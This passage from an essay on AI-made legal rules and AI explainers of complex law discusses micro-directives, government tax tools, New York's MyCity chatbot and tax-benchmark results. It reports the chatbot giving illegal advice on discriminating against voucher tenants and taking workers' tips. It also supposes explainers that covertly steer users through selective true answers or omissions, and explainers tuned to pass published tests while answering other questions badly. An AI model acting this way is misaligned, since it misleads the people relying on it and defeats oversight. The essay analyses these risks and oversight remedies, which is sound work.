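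Endicott and Yeung illustrate the second principle with an overworked tribunal that wants to delegate its simpler cases, either to newly qualified lawyers or to software that perfectly predicts what the tribunal would have decided. The lawyers would sometimes decide differently from the tribunal, but they would hear arguments and decide for reasons. The software would only match patterns in old decisions, so in their view nobody would be responsible for the results.

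This second argument is weaker against a superintelligence, which could presumably hear both sides and give reasons that meet a court's standards. Endicott and Yeung could still insist that a community must govern itself through people and institutions it can hold to account, however good the machine's reasons are.

Neither principle rules out the nurse's changing speed limit. Endicott and Yeung accept smart traffic lights, driving tests marked by machine and personalised drink-driving limits. They suggest that software could judge how well a person was driving instead of relying on their blood alcohol level. It would stop a driver who was dangerous after one glass of wine, but not one who could still drive safely after two.

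But a person going out to dinner wants to know before her first glass whether she can drive home, and this software would tell her only once she was behind the wheel. Under a general limit, she can't measure her blood alcohol at the table, but she can count her drinks and leave a margin. So a command can make planning harder without taking away any power that Endicott and Yeung consider crucial. They say they can't fully list the crucial matters. A supporter of micro-directives could therefore agree with them about wills, marriage and courts, and still propose commands for traffic, taxes and building work.

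### Two meanings of arbitrary

Kolt objects that rules adapting in real time would be neither general nor public, and so would amount to arbitrary power. This objection applies more directly to the nurse, because each command she receives covers one person at one moment, and she can't find out beforehand what it will be.

But a rule can adapt either by giving different results in different conditions or by being rewritten. On French motorways the usual limit falls from 130 kilometres an hour to 110 when it rains. Nobody calls this arbitrary, because the rule linking the limit to the weather stays the same and everyone can learn it. If lawmakers published the catalogue of 144,000 speeds and left it unchanged for five years, it too would be general and public in form, although hardly anyone would read it. Kolt's conclusion follows more clearly if the machine keeps rewriting the catalogue, so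 that people can't rely on yesterday's entries.

The two sides also use the word "arbitrary" differently. For Endicott and Yeung, an action is arbitrary if it doesn't respond to the reasons that ought to guide it. By that definition, a speed limit of 55 in thick fog is somewhat arbitrary, and a well-judged command to drive at 20 is less so. They think some of this arbitrariness is worth accepting in order to have general rules. Kolt is concerned with unrestrained power, which can still issue well-judged commands.

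Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, makes a related distinction between two benefits of predictable law. It lets people plan their affairs, and it restrains governments, because people can understand and contest what the authorities do. Weber imagines software that predicts with certainty how the law will treat any act, but whose answers nobody can work out without running it. He grants that people could plan very efficiently with it. But they would lose the restraint on government, because they could neither follow the reasoning behind an answer nor contest it.

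Kolt also worries that AI systems might detect nearly everyone who breaks the law, whereas officials today detect only some. If the nurse's limit can change every minute and she drives 45 minutes each way, twenty days a month, she could receive up to 1,800 commands a month. If she missed one in a hundred, she would break the law eighteen times. Kolt worries more about the political effects, because people who deliberately broke an unjust law, or wanted to challenge it in court, might be punished before anyone had heard their case.

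He also points out that AI systems could write or enforce the rules that apply to them, and might make those rules lenient. If the system that drafted a law and the system that judged cases under it were built on the same model, they would probably share biases. A person who appealed against a bad command might get the same bad answer.

### Much of the law is already uncertain

Supporters of micro-directives can reply that their critics compare them with an ideal rather than with existing law. Much existing law consists of standards, and people often can't tell what a standard requires until a court decides. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit for cars with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The change led to a lot of litigation, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it didn't give drivers enough notice of what it required. Law & Liberty's *Rules,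 Standards, and the Era of Computation* suggests that an app could solve this problem by predicting what a court would consider reasonable, given the road, the weather and the time of day. The app couldn't tell a driver next month's speeds, but she couldn't know those under Montana's standard either, and she would now have a clear answer on the day.

The reply is even stronger when the relevant facts don't change from minute to minute. For example, someone thinking of driving for Uber may need to know whether the law would treat her as an employee, which can affect her taxes and her rights at work. Courts weigh many considerations, especially how much control the company has over her, and they may not decide until long after she has started. The legal scholar Benjamin Alarie has claimed that software can predict, with more than 98 per cent confidence, how Canada's tax court would classify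 a worker. Endicott and Yeung say they don't know what this claim is based on, or quite what it means. But if software could come close to that, a driver could describe her contract before signing it, see how different terms would change the answer, and choose accordingly.

This would help her plan as well as obey, because unlike the nurse, she can know most of the relevant facts a month ahead. The same is true of someone who wants to extend a house, sell a business or leave money to a stepchild. Speed limits, a favourite example in this debate, are unusual because the relevant facts change so quickly. With better prediction, people could know much more than they do today about their legal position under many of the laws that affect their biggest decisions.

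This reply has limits. Endicott and Yeung note that only a tiny share of legal complaints reach judgment, so software may have little to learn from when a case is unusual. The reply also supports micro-directives only as a replacement for vague standards. Where a clear rule already works fairly well, replacing it would take away something people can plan around.

Predicting a court's decision is also different from replacing the court. If the software only advises, a judge can still disagree with it, give reasons and develop the law. Endicott and Yeung object to making its output binding, though they allow that a system with a right of appeal might be acceptable. But a prediction that binds nobody may be worthless to the person who relies on it. Lawmakers could deal with this by protecting anyone who followed the official prediction in good faith, while leaving courts free to decide later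 cases differently.

### Asking in advance

The nurse's uncertainty has three sources. She doesn't know what the weather, traffic and her record will be, she doesn't know which speeds the catalogue gives for them, and the catalogue may change before she starts the job. Only the first is unavoidable, and it matters less if she can ask about hypothetical cases, such as her limit on a wet Tuesday in heavy traffic. The system might also combine its answers with past weather and traffic records and tell her that she would get to work within 40 minutes on nineteen mornings out of twenty, which is probably all she needs to decide about the job. If the system answers only for the present moment, she has to take the job to learn how long the commute usually takes.

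Even if she could ask unlimited questions, the answers wouldn't fully replace a rule she understood. If she is comparing three jobs, two homes and three shifts in six kinds of weather, she has 108 questions to ask. Software could answer them all in a moment, but the answers would cover only the options she had thought of. If she knew that the limit fell sharply after half past seven, whatever the weather, she might think to ask the hospital for an earlier start.

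An answer is also of little use for planning if it can change before the person acts on it. Tax authorities in many countries already give binding rulings on transactions that people are considering, and a machine could do the same. A family that learns in March that an extension would be lawful needs that answer to still hold in May, when the builders have poured the foundations. But a speed limit should be able to change during a journey in case fog comes down. It would make sense to fix commands for longest where people make expensive commitments relying on them, and to let them change quickly where the danger can change quickly.

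Keeping answers fixed would hold back improvements, as precedent does, and would treat similar people differently. Two neighbours with identical plans might come under different laws because one asked in March and the other in June, and anyone who wanted to buy either house would have to find out which law applied to it.

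## AI systems that explain complex rules to each person

A family doesn't need to read the building regulations if it can get an answer about its house extension that will stay valid. If an AI explainer could give such answers about every rule, the designer might not need to keep any rule simple. The parking formula could use several hundred quantities, and drivers would plan by asking the explainer about it instead of learning it.

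### Planning by asking

Suppose Rosa cares for her father, works part-time and gets help with her rent under rules that fill 900 pages. Her employer offers her Saturday shifts. She asks an AI explainer how much she would have left each month if she took them, and how that would change if her son moved back home. Within a minute, she knows enough to decide. A good explainer would also suggest options she hadn't thought of, such as working six hours instead of eight to stay below a cut-off.

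People who can afford accountants already have someone to explain complex tax rules to them, and an AI system that explained rules would give everyone else the same help. If it worked, people could predict how even a complex rule would apply to them, and a designer could choose the best rule, however complex, without making it harder for people to plan.

Rosa might even let the AI system fill in her forms. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language models take part in procedures that match people with jobs or school places. The models reported their preferences honestly much more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. But they weren't always more honest under top trading cycles, where lying never helps, than under a procedure where it sometimes does.

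### Simple answers about complex law

Governments already run simpler tools of this kind. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) surveyed the tools that American federal agencies use to explain the law. One, the immigration service's virtual assistant Emma, had responded to more than 35 million inquiries. Their main example is the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. A taxpayer picks a topic and answers a series of questions, and the tool displays an answer (Cauble, 2026).

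Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity*, use the title word for government explanations that present the law clearly and simply without revealing or reducing its complexity. The tools that give these explanations sometimes present unsettled law as settled or leave out exceptions, which favours the taxpayer in some cases but not in others. In one of their examples, discussed in TaxProf Blog's *Exceptional Cases* (2025), the IRS's tool tells an imaginary user that she can't deduct the cost of a home health aide, although she arguably can in her unusual circumstances. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS chose to give answers that are right for most people, even though they would be wrong for some.

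Blank and Osofsky argue that simplexity is more powerful in an automated tool than in a leaflet because the tool personalises its answer. Someone who has just answered ten questions about her own life has good reason to think the result takes her circumstances into account.

These findings only partly apply to a much better explainer. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that federal guidance tools have so far made limited use of AI. A more capable system could keep track of every exception and ask the extra question about the health aide. But an agency might still prefer short answers that suit most people, because they are cheaper to produce and users like them. The agencies in the study typically evaluated their tools by surveying users, which misses wrong answers that users are happy with.

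### Who pays for a wrong answer

In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a graduate asks the tax tool about the cost of an MBA and comes away wrongly believing that he can deduct it. Notice & Comment explains that relying on the tool would not entitle him to better tax treatment. He could plan two years of study around the answer and still have to pay the tax.

Blank and Osofsky recommended that a tool's statements bind the government agency when everyone gets the same statement. When an answer depends on what the user typed, they recommended only that users who reasonably relied on it be protected from penalties. The federal body that commissioned their study adopted 20 of their recommendations but rejected the protection from penalties, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*.

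Jiaxing Huang's case shows how large the penalties can be, although her advice came from a private company's software. Her parents gave her money to help her settle in America and buy a house. According to Parker Tax Publishing, the advice in the tax program TurboTax was that people who receive a cash gift "don't report anything", however large it is. But Huang had to file a form because the gifts came from abroad. When she found this out in 2018 and filed late, the IRS automatically charged her $62,496 for one year and $28,743 for another. Concepcion, a law firm, reports that a court has since let her argue that relying on the software was a reasonable excuse, but this early ruling did not decide the case.

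A better explainer would have asked Huang where her parents lived. She had no reason to mention it, because people who don't know a rule also don't know which facts matter under it. An explainer that replaces the rule therefore has to ask for every fact that might matter, and Rosa might have to answer many questions about her Saturday shifts. It could ask fewer by reading her bank records and messages, but only if she gave it access.

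### The MyCity chatbot

In 2023, New York City launched a more conversational explainer, a chatbot for business owners, as part of its MyCity digital services project. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found serious errors. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which help people on low incomes pay their rent. It also wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

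These errors most threatened people who weren't using the chatbot. A tenant would never see the answer that had encouraged a landlord to refuse her application. Asking the chatbot herself might not help, because it could give her a different answer and she wouldn't know what the landlord had read. If everyone had learned one short rule against refusing vouchers, she could have told him he was breaking it.

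The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the city left the chatbot online after journalists had published its mistakes. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, had said of a similar failure at an airline that government must not lose people's trust "even one time".

In January 2026 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would close the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste when explaining a $12 billion gap in the city's budget, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). He put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. VICE describes it as discontinued. TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally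 unusable business* reports that the former mayor, Eric Adams, had defended it by saying that improvements would make it the best chatbot of its kind.

Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the chatbot's errors are weak evidence of how accurate an explainer could be today. They are better evidence of how institutions handle a faulty explainer, since a city government knew that its chatbot was giving illegal advice and kept it running for well over a year.

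### How accurate the answers are now

*Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on American tax returns written by accountants. A return counted as right only if every figure was correct. The models first worked from the taxpayer's details and the official instructions, and some then tried again with web search. In a separate test, each model turned the forms and instructions into a computer program, ran it on sample returns with known answers, and rewrote the parts that gave wrong results. The table shows the share of returns for the 2025 tax year that were entirely right. The last column gives results for the better of two repair methods.

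| Model | On its own | With web search | Using a program it wrote and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 95% |

The percentages are consistent with fifty returns in the first two columns and forty in the last, so the columns may not be exactly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. An explainer that consults a tested program is far more reliable than one that works out each answer from scratch, and Rosa could use it without seeing any of the program's more than 10,000 lines of code.

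Tax forms are also unusually easy. Officials have already turned the law into numbered boxes with instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and few questions about the law come in that form. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested models on 115 questions from German tax law exams, which require legal reasoning as well as arithmetic. Most general-purpose open models scored below 25 per cent. Many of these models were small, so the result doesn't show what the best systems can do.

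### Ten answers that all have to be right

A plan often depends on several answers at once. Suppose each answer is right 95 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and Rosa's plan rests on ten answers. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four plans in ten would contain at least one mistake. To make 95 per cent of such plans wholly right, the explainer would need to get about 99.5 per cent of individual answers right.

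Real errors tend to cluster. With web search, GPT-6 got 88.6 per cent of individual figures right. If its errors had been independent and each return had only ten figures, about 30 per cent of returns would have been entirely right, but 66 per cent were. Clustering means that fewer plans fail, but the same people may get most of the mistakes. If all the wrong answers went to the 5 per cent of users with the most unusual lives, their plans would fail and everyone else's would work. The explainer's average accuracy would be 95 per cent, but that figure would be useless to the people whose plans failed.

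Asking "what if" can also make errors more likely to affect the final plan, because each extra option a person explores is another chance to find one that looks good only by mistake. Suppose Rosa describes twenty ways of arranging her work, of which only two would let her keep her rent support. An explainer that is right 95 per cent of the time will on average approve 1.9 of the two good arrangements and 0.9 of the eighteen bad ones. Rosa will choose from the approved arrangements, about a third of which are bad, so her risk is much higher than 5 per cent. She could reduce it by having a second system, one that makes different mistakes, check the arrangement she chose.

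### Describing one mechanism in different ways

Rosa may also misunderstand a correct explanation, or understand it and ignore it. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving people different descriptions of deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching people with places. When it is used for schools, each student ranks the schools and applies to her first choice. Every school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until no school rejects anyone. A student can never gain by ranking the schools dishonestly, but many people fear that they will waste their first choice on a popular school.

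The usual explanation of a matching mechanism goes through its rounds. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) propose what they call a menu description instead. Suppose Maya is applying to three schools. The other students' rankings and the schools' priorities determine which schools would take her, say Hill and Park but not Lake. She gets whichever of those two she ranked higher. Since her own list can't change which schools would take her, she has no reason to put Park above Hill unless she prefers it.

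In the experiment, a menu description was significantly better than the other descriptions at conveying that honesty is safe. But on average, the description had only a small effect on what people did. People whose understanding was above a certain level nearly always ranked honestly, though they may have been more careful people who would have done so with any description.

Real applicants may not do much better than experimental subjects. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) found that parents, who face this decision in real life, ranked schools honestly at nearly the same rate as students.

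The menu description is short, but it isn't simplexity, because it is exactly true and has no exceptions. An AI explainer could be very good at finding such statements, but it can truthfully tell Maya that honesty is always safe only because the designers gave the procedure that property. For a formula with several hundred unrelated adjustments, there is no equally useful sentence for an explainer to find.

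AI systems benefit from clear descriptions too. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older language models rank schools under deferred acceptance. A short statement that a rejected application moves to the next choice cut the average error in their rankings from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. In auctions, the models bid closer to the right amount when the price rose on a clock than when bids were sealed, much as Li's students had. More capable models already bid almost perfectly, so they had little to gain. But a superintelligence could write rules that even the best AI systems struggle to explain, and simpler rules might then help those systems as well as the people who use them.

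Zhu and colleagues also scored the short plans that the models wrote before each bid. Changes that improved the bids didn't always improve the plans, and some changed the plans without improving the bids. Rosa therefore shouldn't judge an explainer's advice by how well the explainer justifies it.

### If every answer were right

Even if the explainer never makes a mistake and Rosa understands everything it tells her, she can learn how a rule treats her but not what other people have been told. The households with private parking rates had the same problem. If her sister asks about sharing Rosa's flat, the answer may depend on facts that Rosa doesn't know and the explainer shouldn't reveal.

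When people's choices depend on one another, more than one forecast can be accurate, so accuracy doesn't settle what the explainer should say. Suppose a town's market has twenty traders, and each will renew her stall only if she expects at least ten of the others to renew theirs. Every trader asks the explainer what the others will do. If it tells them all that everyone else will stay, they all stay, and if it tells them that everyone else will leave, they all leave. Either forecast turns out to be correct, so the explainer decides whether the market survives, and no test of its accuracy could reveal this. If it chose the forecast that its owner preferred and didn't mention the other one, it would be covertly steering the traders with true answers. The traders would do better to meet and ask it what happens in both cases.

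People would also find it harder to criticise a rule they knew only through answers about their own cases. Each Uber driver could see her pay for a trip, but it took data pooled from more than a million trips to show that the company was taking larger shares of larger fares. An explainer could describe such patterns if asked, but its summary would have to leave out most of a very complex rule, and people would be debating the summary. If the summary captured nearly everything that mattered, the designer could have adopted it as the rule, as Koster and colleagues did with the flower game. If it didn't, the public debate would rest on simplexity.

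Amending the rule would be harder still. A citizen who dislikes a parking charge of two pounds can campaign for one pound. Under the formula, she could ask for a version that is kinder to carers, and an AI system could produce one by changing three hundred numbers. She would choose the aim, which has some value, but both she and the elected council voting on the change would depend on the system to decide what counts as kinder and who should pay for it.

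An explainer can also serve the rule's author without giving any false answers. Suppose Rosa asks whether Saturday shifts would reduce her rent support, and the explainer correctly tells her they would cost her £20 a week but doesn't mention that the same hours on a weekday evening would cost her nothing. If the author wants to spend less on rent support, this omission saves money each time. Rosa can't notice it unless she already suspects there is a better option.

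### Rival explainers

One remedy is to let people consult explainers that don't work for the author of the rules. If three independent explainers are each right 95 per cent of the time, and Rosa follows the majority on a yes-or-no question, she gets the right answer about 99.3 per cent of the time. A plan that depends on ten such answers would be entirely right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single explainer. Competing explainers would also have a reason to mention the weekday evenings, since doing so could win her business.

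But the rival explainers' errors may not be independent. Procedurally Taxing, a blog about tax procedure, notes that accountants, tax lawyers and developers of commercial software all rely on the IRS's simplified publications. AI explainers trained on the same publications would probably repeat the same simplifications. Suppose all three explainers get the same 2 per cent of questions wrong, and their other errors are independent. Each is still right 95 per cent of the time, but the majority answer is now right about 97.7 per cent of the time, and only about 79 per cent of plans that depend on ten answers are entirely right. Adding more explainers barely helps, because they would all get the same 2 per cent wrong.

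Rivals therefore need the rule itself, not just its author's description of it. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies publish the full decision tree behind any tool that uses one, and keep a public archive of changes to the tool's statements. For a machine-made rule, the equivalent would be publishing the program and every past version of it. If the author publishes only answers, rivals have to reconstruct the rule from them, as Uber's drivers did.

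### Public test questions

A second remedy is to publish a test made of questions with agreed answers and require every explainer to pass it. A disability charity could add cases like the one about the home health aide, so that the test gives people in unusual situations more weight than their numbers alone would. A single test question about vouchers would also have given New York a clear reason to take its chatbot down in 2024.

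An explainer could pass a test and still be wrong about a rare combination of circumstances. Han and colleagues used sample returns to repair their programs. These returns covered about 93 per cent of the boxes on the forms but only 44 per cent of the branches, the alternative paths that the calculation can take. Even their final test covered only about 73 per cent of the branches. If the questions were a random sample of real cases, 51 right answers in a row would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 6 per cent. It takes about 300 in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

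The trusted answers used to check an AI's work can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 calculations written by Claude Opus 5.5 with trusted versions. An AI programming tool proved that 43 of them always gave the same results as the trusted versions, and found cases where the other seven differed. Opus was wrong in six of those seven. In the seventh, the trusted version wrongly gave widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 stated in the official instructions.

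A hostile author could also prepare an explainer to answer the published questions well and other questions badly. Examiners could keep the questions secret until the test was over and disguise them as ordinary inquiries. This would work against a careless author, but a superintelligence might recognise a disguised test as easily as a false forecast.

### Checking a far more capable author

How well people could check an explainer depends on what they ask it. If the author has published the rule as a fixed program, anyone can run it on Rosa's details and compare the result with the answer she got. The author's intelligence gives it no advantage here, because the same program and the same details always produce the same result. A mathematical proof that two calculations always agree can extend this to cases nobody has tried, and a short, well-understood program can check the proof even if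 no human could have found it. But these checks only show that the explainer matches the published program. People would still have to judge whether the program matches what lawmakers meant by words such as "reasonable" or "carer".

People have even less to check when an answer is binding. If the agency must honour what its explainer told Rosa, she only has to keep the answer and compare it with her next payment. The agency bears the cost of mistakes, which gives it a reason to improve the explainer. But binding answers also give people a reason to look for mistakes. If an explainer gets each version of a question wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently, someone who rewords a question twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The agency could reasonably refuse to honour an answer obtained this way or by giving false details. It would also have to make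 sure that the explainer was not set up to avoid costly mistakes by answering fewer questions.

Neither method works for questions about what a rule will do to the town or whether the author rejected a better one, because there is no program to run and no payment to compare. A rival explainer would have to forecast how thousands of people would respond. A much less capable rival might miss effects the author had planned for. A rival as capable as the author could find them, but people would have as much trouble checking the rival as checking the author.

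They could still learn something when the two systems disagreed. If one system forecast that a parking charge would close the market and the other forecast that it wouldn't, the council could try the charge on a few streets first. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the systems might have learned from the same data, or might both benefit if the market closed.
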